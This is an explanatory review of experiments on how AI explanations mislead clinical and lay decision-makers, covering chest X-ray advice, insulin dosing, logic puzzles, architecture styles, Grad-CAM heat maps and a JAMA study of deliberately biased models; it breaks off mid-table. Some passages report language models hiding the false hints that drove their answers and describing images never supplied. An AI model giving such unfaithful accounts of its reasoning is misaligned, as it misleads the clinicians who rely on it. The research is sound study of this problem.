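# Misleading AI explanations and the accuracy of medical decisions

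## How an explanation can mislead, and how the harm is measured

A medical decision support system is software that suggests a diagnosis, a finding on an image, a drug or a dose to a clinician. Many of these systems also show a reason for the suggestion, which is meant to help the clinician tell good suggestions from bad ones. Researchers call the field that develops such explanations explainable AI, or XAI. Experiments with doctors, students and lay people have tested whether the explanations help, and in several of them the explanations led people to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

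*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI system wrongly proposes alveolar haemorrhage, which is bleeding into the small air sacs of the lung, to a doctor reading a chest X-ray. The system shows its reason next to the image. That reason contains a good deal of accurate information about the X-ray, and doctors who see it tend to agree with the wrong diagnosis. Radiologists had rated each reason for factual correctness beforehand. The system produces two separate outputs: the advice, which is what it proposes, and the explanation, which is what it shows as the reason for its advice.

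### Four kinds of explanation

A heat map, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay that marks the image regions with the most influence on the system's output. Software derives it from signals inside the model. For a patient record, the nearest equivalent is a list of features, such as age or oxygen level, ranked by how far each one pushed the output up or down. Other systems show similar past cases with known diagnoses and leave the clinician to compare them with the current case. Written explanations, usually generated by a language model, give the reason in ordinary sentences and can read much like a line from a colleague's report.

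### Why advice and explanation fail separately

In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues point out that the components that produce the advice and the explanation typically run independently and often use different techniques. Most systems therefore do not work out their reasons first and then base their advice on them. In the chest X-ray system above, an image classifier picked the finding. A text generator then wrote an explanation, taking the chosen label as one of its inputs, and a separate procedure drew the heat map from the classifier. Once the classifier had chosen alveolar haemorrhage, the generator was bound to write about alveolar haemorrhage. Because the generator had learned from real radiology reports, it used a radiologist's phrasing whether the label was right or wrong.

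General-purpose language models produce the answer and the explanation in one stream of text, but the explanation can still omit what led to the answer. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* on three leading models of 2025: GPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They added a false hint to each of 100 medical exam questions, stating that a wrong option was correct. The models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time. When the explanation left out the hint, the reader got a medical argument for an answer that had come mostly from the hint.

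A model can even write an explanation of an image it was never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without supplying them, and on average the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. It outscored both the leading image-reading models and the radiologists by using clues in the wording and structure of the questions, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. A fluent description of a shadow in the left lung is therefore weak evidence that the model used that part of the image.

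### Correctness, faithfulness and persuasiveness

An explanation is correct if its statements about the case are true or, for a heat map, if it marks regions relevant to the case. It is faithful if it reflects how the system reached its advice. It is persuasive if it convinces the person who has to decide.

An explanation can easily have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise pneumonia from a hospital's label in the corner of the film, because that hospital sends many pneumonia patients. A heat map that highlights the label is faithful but incorrect, because the label has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. A paragraph describing a real patch in the lung would be correct and probably persuasive, but unfaithful, because it would have no connection with what the classifier did.

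A radiologist can check correctness against the image, and an experimenter can measure persuasiveness by counting how many people follow the advice. Faithfulness is harder to measure. In one common test, researchers remove a fact that the explanation cites, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. When Afolabi and colleagues deleted the passages behind each reasoning step, one step at a time, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models and 150 exam questions, and found that 23.3% of the cited clinical concepts changed the answer. The share was lower for right answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%).

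Both tests probably exaggerate the problem. An exam question often contains several clues that are each enough to answer it, so a model may give the same answer even after a clue it used is removed. Easy questions are the most likely to have such redundant clues, and models mostly get them right, which may partly explain the odd gap between right and wrong answers. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one clue at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the stated reasons matter. Even so, a clinician cannot infer from a right answer that the explanation is faithful.

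### Four combinations, and the error each invites

An AI's advice can be right or wrong, and so can its explanation, which gives four combinations. Kayser and colleagues illustrate each with a chest X-ray.

| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** | Pneumonia, well explained. The explanation supports the right decision. | Aspiration (inhaled food or fluid), badly explained. The reader may reject the right advice. |
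| **Wrong advice** | Alveolar haemorrhage, well explained. The reader may accept the wrong advice. | Atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), badly explained. The flaws can expose the wrong advice, provided the reader notices them. |

Over-reliance is following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right.

Wrong advice can come with a correct explanation because an X-ray settles little by itself. Bleeding, infection and fluid can all show up as hazy white patches. An explanation may accurately describe a patch and its location but attribute it to the wrong disease. A doctor who checks the description against the X-ray will find that it is accurate, and then has a reason to accept the wrong diagnosis.

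Researchers use the term "white-box paradox" for cases in which a persuasive explanation leads people to accept wrong advice. A white box is a system whose workings are open to view, and this openness was supposed to protect against that error. Cabitza and colleagues use "XAI halo effect" for the opposite error, in which a poor explanation leads people to reject right advice. The term comes from psychology, where a halo effect occurs when an impression of one trait affects the judgement of another. Here a low opinion of the explanation lowers people's opinion of the advice.

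Cabitza and colleagues also describe two faults that make an explanation poor. It may be incoherent with the advice, as when a system reports no fracture but its heat map highlights one. Or it may be irrelevant to the case, as when the system reports a fracture but the heat map highlights an empty corner of the image. Some explanations have both faults.

Researchers use the word "misleading" in different ways. Kayser and colleagues use it only for a correct explanation of wrong advice, whereas Cabitza and colleagues apply it to explanations that are incoherent or irrelevant. In a broader sense that covers both, a misleading explanation is one that moves its reader away from the right decision, whether or not its statements are true.

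### Why an experiment needs three conditions

Wrong advice misleads people even without an explanation. So if clinicians do worse with an AI system that explains its advice than they do on their own, that comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from the explanation. An experiment needs three conditions: no AI, advice only, and advice with an explanation. Comparing the last two isolates the explanation's effect.

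Suppose that, on cases the AI gets wrong, clinicians decide correctly 70% of the time without AI, 60% with its advice alone, and 52% with the advice and an explanation. The advice lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the explanation lowers it by 8 more. An experimenter who left out the advice-only group would see only the total drop of 18 points and might attribute all of it to the explanation. Leaving out the no-AI group would hide the 10-point drop caused by the advice, which is the larger part of the harm.

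Cases where the AI is right need to be counted separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases and that both its advice and its explanation help in those 80.

| Invented accuracy figures | No AI | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 70% | 60% | 52% |
| AI right (80 cases) | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| All 100 cases | 70% | 80% | 82.4% |

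Averaged over all the cases, the explanation seems to help by 2.4 points, which hides the 8-point loss. With these figures, the explanation would raise average accuracy unless the AI was wrong in more than about 38% of cases. Whether the explanation is worth using depends on the kinds of errors, since an accuracy figure counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan equally.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% overall. When the advice was right, participants followed it 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without. The researchers caution that this is not evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong. An explanation that made people more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong, would also produce a gain on those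 trials.

In medical studies, including an advice-only group can change the conclusion about whether explanations help. The study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured clinicians' balanced accuracy, which is the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless lesions. It was 66.2% without AI and 72.3% with advice only, and explanations brought no further significant gain. Without the advice-only group, the explanations would have seemed to cause an improvement that the advice had already produced. In a later eye-tracking study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised accuracy slightly, from 79.9% with advice only to 82.7%. Both studies averaged over cases with right and wrong advice, so either result could hide a loss of accuracy when the advice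 was wrong.

If the same clinicians work under every condition and always see the explanations last, the effects of practice or fatigue can be mistaken for an effect of the explanations. Careful experimenters shuffle the order or assign different clinicians to each condition.

### The evidence in medical imaging

Much of the research falls well short of this standard. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases up to November 2025 for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. They found 51, nearly half of them from 2025, with 861 participants in all and a median of 10 per study. They rated only 8 studies at low risk of bias, 13 at moderate risk and 31 at high risk. (The ratings add up to 52, one more than the number of studies.)

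Part of that severity comes from the reviewers' own rule, which classed every study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high-risk, regardless of its other merits. They concede that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but the rule is easy to defend here because an effect of a few percentage points is hard to detect with nine clinicians.

The eight low-risk studies also offer less evidence than their rating suggests. The largest tested 118 people without medical expertise, so the review's total of 861 "clinicians" is at least 118 too high. Several others mainly asked clinicians whether they liked or understood the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues describe an effect, or no effect, on clinicians' diagnoses for only three of the eight. Heat maps gave 35 neurosurgeons no significant benefit beyond the advice itself. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations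 grew more detailed. In the third study, 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses when a system with heat maps ran in their department during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Of the 51 studies, 37 used heat maps or other influence scores, and 11 used explanations by example. The review's table of methods includes no explanations written by a language model, so evidence on those has to come from other sources.

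The choice of measures also limits these studies. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 reported that explanations increased it, but more trust helps only when the advice is reliable. Of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions, 23 reported an improvement. Only 6 studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, for instance by including cases that the AI had misclassified. Two of those found a benefit, both with designs meant to make clinicians deliberate; two found harm, one found mixed effects and one found no effect. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether they learn when to distrust an explanation.

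## Right advice with a wrong explanation: logic puzzles and insulin doses

When an AI system's advice is right, an incorrect explanation can do immediate harm only by leading people to choose something else, because anyone who follows the advice decides correctly. Cabitza and colleagues named this error the XAI halo effect and ran an experiment to look for it. The participants were 22 students on a master's course in artificial intelligence, who solved logic puzzles rather than medical cases.

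### Nineteen puzzles and a simulated chatbot

Each student worked through 19 puzzles of moderate to high difficulty, including number patterns, deductions, diagrams and anagrams. They typed or uploaded each puzzle into what looked like ChatGPT, but the researchers had prepared all the replies in advance. Each reply gave an answer and a reason for it. The student then picked one of four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

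The simulated chatbot was right on 13 puzzles and wrong on 6. Seven of the right answers came with a correct explanation and six with a misleading one. All six wrong answers had misleading explanations. The researchers put nine of the right answers first to build trust in the chatbot.

One of the puzzles asks which word in a group does not belong. The right answer is "flowers", because all the other words are names of particular flowers. The chatbot told the student to choose "flowers" but gave the wrong reason, that the other words were colours. This could sound plausible because some words, such as "rose" and "violet" in English, name both a flower and a colour.

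Cabitza and colleagues describe two faults an explanation can have, incoherence with the advice and irrelevance to the case. The experiment tested only irrelevance. The "flowers" explanation is coherent because it argues for the word that the chatbot proposed. An explanation that contradicted the advice would be easier to recognize as faulty, and people might react to it quite differently.

The students did worse on the six badly explained puzzles than on the seven well-explained ones (p < 0.001). The common-language effect size was 0.79, meaning that a randomly drawn student's score on the well-explained puzzles would be higher than a randomly drawn student's score on the badly explained ones about 79% of the time. The advice helped in both conditions, but it helped more on average when the explanation was correct.

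Weaker students seemed to lose more accuracy. When the researchers ranked the class by accuracy, the drop was larger in the bottom quarter than in the top quarter (p = 0.04). With 22 students, each quarter is only five or six people. The ranking also appears to come from the same experiment, so losing points on the badly explained puzzles made a student more likely to end up in the bottom quarter. A separate test of ability would have avoided this bias.

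### Did the explanations cause the errors?

Every student saw the same six puzzles with misleading explanations and the same seven others with correct ones, so the gap in accuracy could come from differences between the puzzles rather than the explanations. The usual remedy is to give each puzzle a correct explanation for half the students and a misleading one for the other half.

Cabitza and colleagues reply that the badly explained puzzles were the easier ones, so the true effect should if anything be larger than the one they measured. This weakens the objection, but they give no figures for the puzzles' difficulty, and with so few puzzles of each kind, one or two unusual ones could shift the average a good deal.

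The order of the puzzles is another possible cause. The chatbot answered the first nine puzzles correctly but got six of the remaining ten wrong. A student who noticed the change had good reason to distrust the chatbot, whatever its explanations were like. Only seven of the thirteen right answers had correct explanations, so at least two of the six with misleading explanations must have been among the first nine. The researchers do not report where the other four fell. If they came late, some of the students' distrust may have been a response to the chatbot's earlier wrong answers.

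The researchers also used the wrong statistical test. The Mann-Whitney U test is meant for two separate groups of people, but the same 22 students supplied both sets of scores. This mistake probably did not create the result, because students who are good at one set of puzzles tend to be good at the other, and a test that ignores this pairing is usually less sensitive. A bigger problem is that the test treats only the students as a sample, not the puzzles. The tiny p-value is therefore good evidence that students like these would do worse on these six puzzles than on these seven, but much weaker evidence about misleading explanations in general.

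There was also no advice-only group. A correct explanation of a logic puzzle is close to a proof, since the reader can follow the steps and see that the answer has to be right. Such explanations may well have raised accuracy above what people would have achieved with the answer alone. If so, the misleading explanations might have neither helped nor harmed accuracy compared with the answer alone.

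### Distrust or satisfaction

Cabitza and colleagues give two accounts of why the students made mistakes. When they define the halo effect, they write that wrong explanations make people wary, so people discard the advice. In discussing their results, they suggest instead that the students were satisfied with the explanation and so stopped checking whether the advice was correct.

These accounts predict opposite behaviour. A student who distrusts the chatbot may reject its answer and get the puzzle wrong, while a satisfied student accepts the answer and gets the puzzle right, because the chatbot's answer was correct in these six puzzles. Anyone who believed the explanation about colours would still have chosen "flowers". Satisfaction could cause errors only if the explanation supported a different option from the advice, but the researchers had designed these explanations to agree with the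 advice. Their claim that the students did not suspect they had followed a wrong suggestion doesn't fit either, because the suggestion was correct.

Their main evidence for satisfaction is that confidence did not differ significantly between the two sets of puzzles (p = 0.086). They take this as a sign that the students never noticed the faults. With 22 people, a p-value of 0.086 is poor evidence that confidence was the same. The students were also rating their own final answers, so someone who spotted a faulty explanation, ignored the chatbot and trusted their own reasoning could have been confident and still wrong. Asking them whether each explanation made sense would have been more informative.

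Another result is more consistent with distrust. Misleading explanations were associated with a significantly larger "conservatism bias", a tendency to stick to one's own first decision despite advice. But this result is hard to interpret too. By the researchers' description, students gave only one answer per puzzle, after seeing the advice, so it is unclear what their first decision was.

Earlier research is mixed on whether faulty explanations lower trust. Cabitza and colleagues cite an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which "placebic" explanations, worded like reasons but empty of information, earned about as much trust as real ones. They also cite one by Ebermann and colleagues in which explanations that contradicted the system's decision worsened people's mood and lowered their opinion of the system. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) briefly reviews such work and also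 reports mixed results. In some studies explanations increased trust even when they were incorrect, and in others nonsensical explanations reduced it. One possible reason is that a fault can lower trust only if the reader notices it, and an open contradiction is easier to notice than an empty reason.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) makes the general case for the distrust account. It argues, without testing the claim experimentally, that unfaithful or overly complex explanations can lead people to question AI outputs that would have helped them. Some designers deliberately raise doubt, hoping to protect people from wrong advice, but doubt only does harm when the advice is right.

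Cabitza and colleagues recommend that a system give no explanation when its confidence in its advice is low. This could prevent some persuasive explanations of wrong advice, but it would do little about the "flowers" case, where the reason was faulty and a system's confidence in its answer could be quite high.

### Shuffled reasons for an insulin dose

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested incorrect explanations on clinicians choosing insulin doses. Titration means adjusting a dose step by step. For hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, doctors choose the next dose based on recent blood glucose readings, recent insulin doses, other medicines and facts such as weight and kidney function. The researchers had a deep-learning model that proposes a dose from the same record, and they wanted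 to explain its proposals to doctors.

Their explanation lists up to ten items, each with a number for how far it pushed the proposed dose up or down. Software calculates these numbers by repeatedly changing which parts of the record the model can use and averaging each part's effect on the proposed dose. The method also measures any extra effect that two parts have in combination. For example, if high glucose alone adds 1 unit of insulin and a recent dose cut alone adds 1 unit, but the two together add 3, the list can show the extra unit as a separate item.

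The first version of the list contained many medical errors. In one case, doctors cut a patient's insulin before lunch from 6 units to 3, and the patient's glucose after lunch rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. A doctor would take this rise as a reason to give more insulin, but the list showed it as a reason to give less. The researchers therefore added medical rules to the calculation, and a panel of three specialists reviewed the output until they were satisfied. In a later evaluation of 40 cases, specialists judged that 74.3% of the items in the revised list correctly gave the feature and the direction and size of its effect, compared with 52.5% for the first version.

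So about a quarter of the items in the improved explanations were still wrong in some respect. The rules also changed only the explanation, not the model that proposes the dose. If the patient's rising glucose really did make that model lower its proposed insulin dose, the corrected list would hide this from the doctor. The explanation would be medically correct but unfaithful to how the model arrived at the dose.

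Eight clinicians, four with one to three years of experience and four with more, tested the improved version on 40 cases. They chose doses first without AI, then with the AI's dose alone, and then with its dose and explanation, with at least a week between stages. A panel of three specialists set the reference doses. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the dose alone and 0.89 with the dose and explanation. The final improvement was not statistically significant. Their confidence on a ten-point scale rose from 7.18 to 7.79 and then to 8.49. All the clinicians saw the same cases at each stage and went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the gains.

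For ten cases, He and colleagues made the explanation in the last stage faulty by shuffling the list, so that features no longer matched their contributions. Suppose the original list has high glucose adding 2 units and poor kidney function taking away 1, because weak kidneys clear insulin more slowly. After shuffling, poor kidney function might add 2 units and high glucose take away 1. The proposed dose stays the same. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled items described a rare but real clinical situation. The clinicians did not know the explanations were faulty.

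The researchers measured the outcome with a benefit score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. The score assigns a value to each of nine situations, presumably the combinations that arise because accuracy and confidence can each improve, stay the same or get worse. With the faulty explanations, the benefit they had seen earlier shrank and in some cases became a loss. The junior doctors were the most affected.

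This experiment is more relevant than the one with logic puzzles because the participants were clinicians choosing a dose. They also saw the AI's dose on its own before they saw the shuffled reasons, which provides the baseline that the puzzle experiment lacked. But the score also depends on confidence, so a negative score doesn't prove that anyone chose a worse dose. A doctor who reads that failing kidneys require more insulin ought to become less confident in the system, and perhaps in the proposed dose. If she then prescribes the same dose as before, the patient is no worse off, yet her lower confidence counts against the explanation. He and colleagues report the average dose error for the main study but not for the ten cases with shuffled reasons, and they describe the difference without a significance test.

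The study was also small. Eight clinicians judged ten cases each, making 80 decisions, and the finding about junior doctors comes from 40 of those. The researchers did not select cases in which the AI's dose was right. The model was off by about one unit on average in the hospital's own data, so in some of the ten cases a clinician who moved away from its proposal may have been correct. The result suggests that clinicians read the explanations and reacted to their content, since a list of the same length and format with scrambled content did not bring the same benefit. How much the scrambled list harmed the doses remains unknown. Kayser and colleagues' chest X-ray experiment also includes right advice with poorly rated explanations, but there the faults came from the system's own output.

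### Beginners and experts

In both experiments the less able or less experienced participants seemed to suffer most, though neither result is strong. In an earlier study of bird identification, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues gave people AI support with explanations that were either correct or deliberately wrong for the bird in the picture. According to the summary in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, again particularly among non-experts.

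The same six researchers describe a bird identification experiment with 136 participants in a later article, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025). Participants first identified each bird on their own, then saw the AI's advice with an explanation, which was either text or a set of example images. Each participant saw both correct and incorrect explanations. An experienced birdwatcher knows how males and females of a species differ, where the species lives and when it migrates, and can use this knowledge to judge the advice without relying on the explanation. A beginner has little besides the explanation to judge the advice by. The researchers draw a parallel with radiology, where a trainee may know some diseases less well than a senior colleague.

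Participants in this experiment never saw the advice without an explanation. Members of the same team added a condition with advice alone in a study of architectural styles.

### Architectural styles, with an advice-only group

Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, asked 160 people in the United States to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture apart. They chose architecture because most people know little about it. After a short introduction to the styles, each participant classified six pictures of buildings without help. For the next twelve pictures, the researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 40, which received no AI advice, advice alone, advice with a correct explanation, or advice with an incorrect explanation. Finally, everyone classified six new pictures without help and described each style in their own words.

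The advice was always right. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote both the correct and the incorrect explanations. For the incorrect ones, the researchers instructed it to mislead the reader with real elements of the picture. In the journal version of the paper, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) add that they checked the advice against the true styles and examined the explanations. The incorrect explanations refer to things visible in the picture but attribute another style's features to the building. For example, a building correctly labelled Art Nouveau might come with a sentence about the upward-pointing vertical lines typical of Art Deco.

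Here the reason conflicts with the advice, whereas the false reason in the "flowers" puzzle supported the right answer. A participant who believed the explanation could have taken it as an argument for another style and chosen wrongly, which was not possible with "flowers". Participants could also click a button at any time to read an accurate description of each style, so they could have discovered the conflict.

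The table gives the results that Spitzer and colleagues report for the four groups. Guessing at random would score 33.3% on the pictures.

| | No AI | Advice only | Advice with correct explanation | Advice with incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the twelve main pictures | 60.8% | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |
| Accuracy on the last six pictures, without AI | 51.3% | 65.4% | 72.5% | 63.3% |
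| Score for written descriptions of the styles | 57.2% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 54.6% |

With the AI present, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than people given correct ones (p = 0.021). They were less than two percentage points behind the advice-only group, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.293). The advice was always right, so every error in the three AI groups was a rejection of right advice, and the error rates directly measure under-reliance. Each group gave 480 answers, so the error rates work out to 58 rejections with the advice alone, 67 with an incorrect explanation and 36 with a correct one.

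Unlike the logic puzzles, this experiment included a comparison with bare advice, and most of the gap between correct and incorrect explanations came from the benefit of correct ones. Correct explanations prevented 22 rejections relative to bare advice, while incorrect ones added nine. Groups of 40 are too small to rule out a harm of a few points from incorrect explanations.

### What people learned

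The researchers were more interested in what would happen after people stopped using the AI. They describe a "misinformation effect", psychologists' term for the way false information received after an event can distort a person's memory of it. Similarly, someone who receives right answers with wrong reasons might learn the wrong reasons and later make mistakes when working alone. This would be serious in medicine, because trainees may learn from a system that they will not always have.

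On the last six pictures, the group that had seen incorrect explanations scored 63.3%, and the group that had seen correct ones scored 72.5%. Spitzer and colleagues count this as support for their hypothesis, but the corrected p-value was 0.085, above the usual limit of 0.05. They also used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The gap between the incorrect-explanation group and the advice-only group was about two points (p = 0.356), or five answers out of 240.

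Much of the larger gap seems to have existed before the AI appeared. Between the first six pictures and the last six, the correct-explanation and advice-only groups improved by the same amount on average. The incorrect-explanation group improved by 2.5 points less, a difference far from significant (p = 0.97). The people with correct explanations must therefore have been about seven points ahead of the advice-only group on the first test. Random assignment can easily produce such a gap with six pictures per person, and the groups did not differ significantly at the start. But adjusting for starting scores shrinks the nine-point gap at the end to 2.5. The same head start may have helped the correct-explanation group a little on the twelve main pictures too.

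All three AI groups, including the one with incorrect explanations, improved by at least 14 points more than the group with no AI. A likely reason is that the AI had in effect shown them twelve correctly labelled examples. People can learn a lot about a visual style from labelled pictures, even when the explanations are wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues also stress that when the AI support ended, accuracy fell most steeply in the incorrect-explanation group, by 22.7 points, from 86.0% to 63.3%. But it fell by 22.5 points in the advice-only group, so nearly all of the drop came from losing advice that was always right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* cites the experiment as having found that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task independently afterwards, which is a stronger claim than these numbers support.

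The written descriptions offer better evidence of mislearning. A language model scored them for correctness against the true characteristics of each style, and the journal version reports that its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, significantly below the advice-only group's 62.4% (p = 0.046). This comparison does isolate the effect of the explanations, and the result is what one would expect if people had absorbed false statements about the styles while still learning to recognise them by eye. However, the p-value is only just below 0.05 and came from another one-sided test. People who had seen correct explanations scored slightly lower than those who had seen none.

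An older experiment may help account for the weak effects of explanations on learning. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), participants used a simulated assistant to answer questions about meals. Those who saw only an explanation, and had to work out the answer from it, learned something about the subject. The experiment found no evidence of learning among those who saw both a recommendation and an explanation. When people already have the answer, they may have little reason to think the explanation through, and a wrong explanation that they barely process will not teach them much either. The assistant in that experiment was always correct, so the point about wrong explanations is an inference.

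Participants in the architecture experiment took about 15 minutes on average, and those in the incorrect-explanation group saw only incorrect explanations. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would produce a mix of correct and incorrect ones. They suggest that longer exposure might entrench the false ideas further, which is plausible for a junior doctor who reads such explanations every day. She might equally learn to ignore them, and a single short session is not enough to tell which would happen.

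## Heat maps on a biased model: hospital clinicians and respiratory failure

A visibly incorrect explanation can reveal that a model's advice is wrong, and regulators have counted on clinicians to notice. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in a randomized study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. They gave hospital clinicians advice from models they had deliberately biased, with heat maps that were supposed to make the bias obvious.

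### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A classifier that recognises pneumonia from a hospital's label on the film is using a shortcut, a clue that appears alongside a disease in the training images but is not a sign of it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives a real example from two public collections of chest X-rays. Some patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. Classifiers did worse at recognising collapsed lungs when the researchers left out the images with drains.

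Classifiers can also use personal traits as shortcuts. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) showed that a classifier can identify a patient's sex, age and body mass index from a single chest X-ray with high accuracy. If nearly all the heart failure patients in the training data are old, the classifier may learn to detect old age instead of heart failure. The researchers trained a classifier on data skewed this way and tested it on patients without the skew. It scored 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier trained to avoid the shortcut scored 0.84.

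The same group later built a model to diagnose the causes of respiratory failure and noticed that it focused on pacemakers when predicting heart failure. In *Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (2021), they suggested that clinicians might recognise such a shortcut and discount the model's output. The *JAMA* experiment tested this suggestion.

### Nine patients and three biased models

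In acute respiratory failure, the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood or clear enough carbon dioxide from it. Common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each cause needs a different treatment.

The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They took part online between April 2022 and January 2023. Each worked through nine vignettes, short case descriptions that included the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately how likely each of the three diseases was. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the first two vignettes had no AI and provided the baseline, the next six came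 with AI advice, and the last came with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague.

The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the AI's advice with heat maps and 231 to see the advice alone. Many other experiments lack an advice-only group. According to the trial registration, as reproduced on the website Syfrah, the advice was a score from 0 to 100 for each disease, and a heat map appeared only if the score was above 50. Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one, and the clinicians did not know which model they were seeing.

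Each clinician saw one of three biased models. One gave a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over. Another gave a high heart failure score to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third gave a high COPD score whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each biased model's scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model.

The team trained a model to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia, so that the heat map would match the pneumonia bias. In the example published by the University of Michigan, the map highlights the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density indicates a patient's age. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, which lie outside the highlighted areas. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it. The map showed fairly accurately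 what the model had used, but it was incorrect as an explanation for pneumonia.

### How software draws the heat map

The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer contains many pattern detectors, each of which produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears at each place in the image. Grad-CAM uses the grids from the last of these layers, where the detectors respond to fairly complex things, such as parts of objects.

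1. The network processes the X-ray and produces a score *y* for one diagnosis, say pneumonia.
2. For every cell in every grid, the software calculates the gradient, which is how much *y* would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly.
3. It averages the gradients across each grid. This gives each pattern *k* a single weight, w(k) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A(k, i, j), where A(k, i, j) is the strength of pattern *k* in the cell at row *i* and column *j*, and Z is the number of cells.
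4. It multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero. The heat in a cell is therefore max(0, Σ w(k) × A(k, i, j)), with the sum running over all the patterns.
5. It stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

In an invented example, suppose there are only two patterns, dense bone with a weight of 2 and clear lung with a weight of −1. In a cell over the collar bone, the pattern strengths are 3 and 1. The total is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the cell glows. In a cell over the lung, the strengths are 0.5 and 2, so the total is −1 and the cell stays blank.

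The addition in step 4 removes the information about which patterns the model found. A bright patch over the bottom of a lung could come from fluid, a drain or breast tissue that reveals the patient's sex, and the three maps could look the same. A reader can see where something raised the score but has to guess what it was and why it counted. Selvaraju and colleagues describe this limit with a photograph of a cat. Their map easily locates the animal but doesn't show why the network labelled it a "tiger cat" in particular. Replacing negative totals with zero also hides regions that counted against the diagnosis. The COPD bias is an extreme case because the filter changes the whole image, so no bright region could identify it as the cause.

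The maps are also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid has 14 rows and 14 columns. On a chest film 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide, enough to cover a rib and the lung beside it.

Some of the *JAMA* researchers later measured how well Grad-CAM identifies what a model relies on. Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues (2024), in *DEPICT*, made pictures containing up to six coloured shapes and built 100 classifiers that gave each shape a known weight. They ranked the shapes by how much Grad-CAM's heat maps overlapped with them. The correlation between these rankings and the true weights was only 0.08. Their own method, which changes one concept at a time in the images' captions and generates new images to test the classifier on, reached 0.92. The comparison favours their method somewhat, because a blurry map gets a lower overlap score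 even if it is centred on the right shape. But LIME, another heat-map-like method, reached 0.73 under the same scoring, so the scoring alone doesn't explain Grad-CAM's poor result.

### What happened to accuracy

The table gives the share of correct diagnostic judgements in each condition. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports the percentages, and The Hospitalist identifies which are for the groups with heat maps.

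| | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, advice only | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model, advice with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
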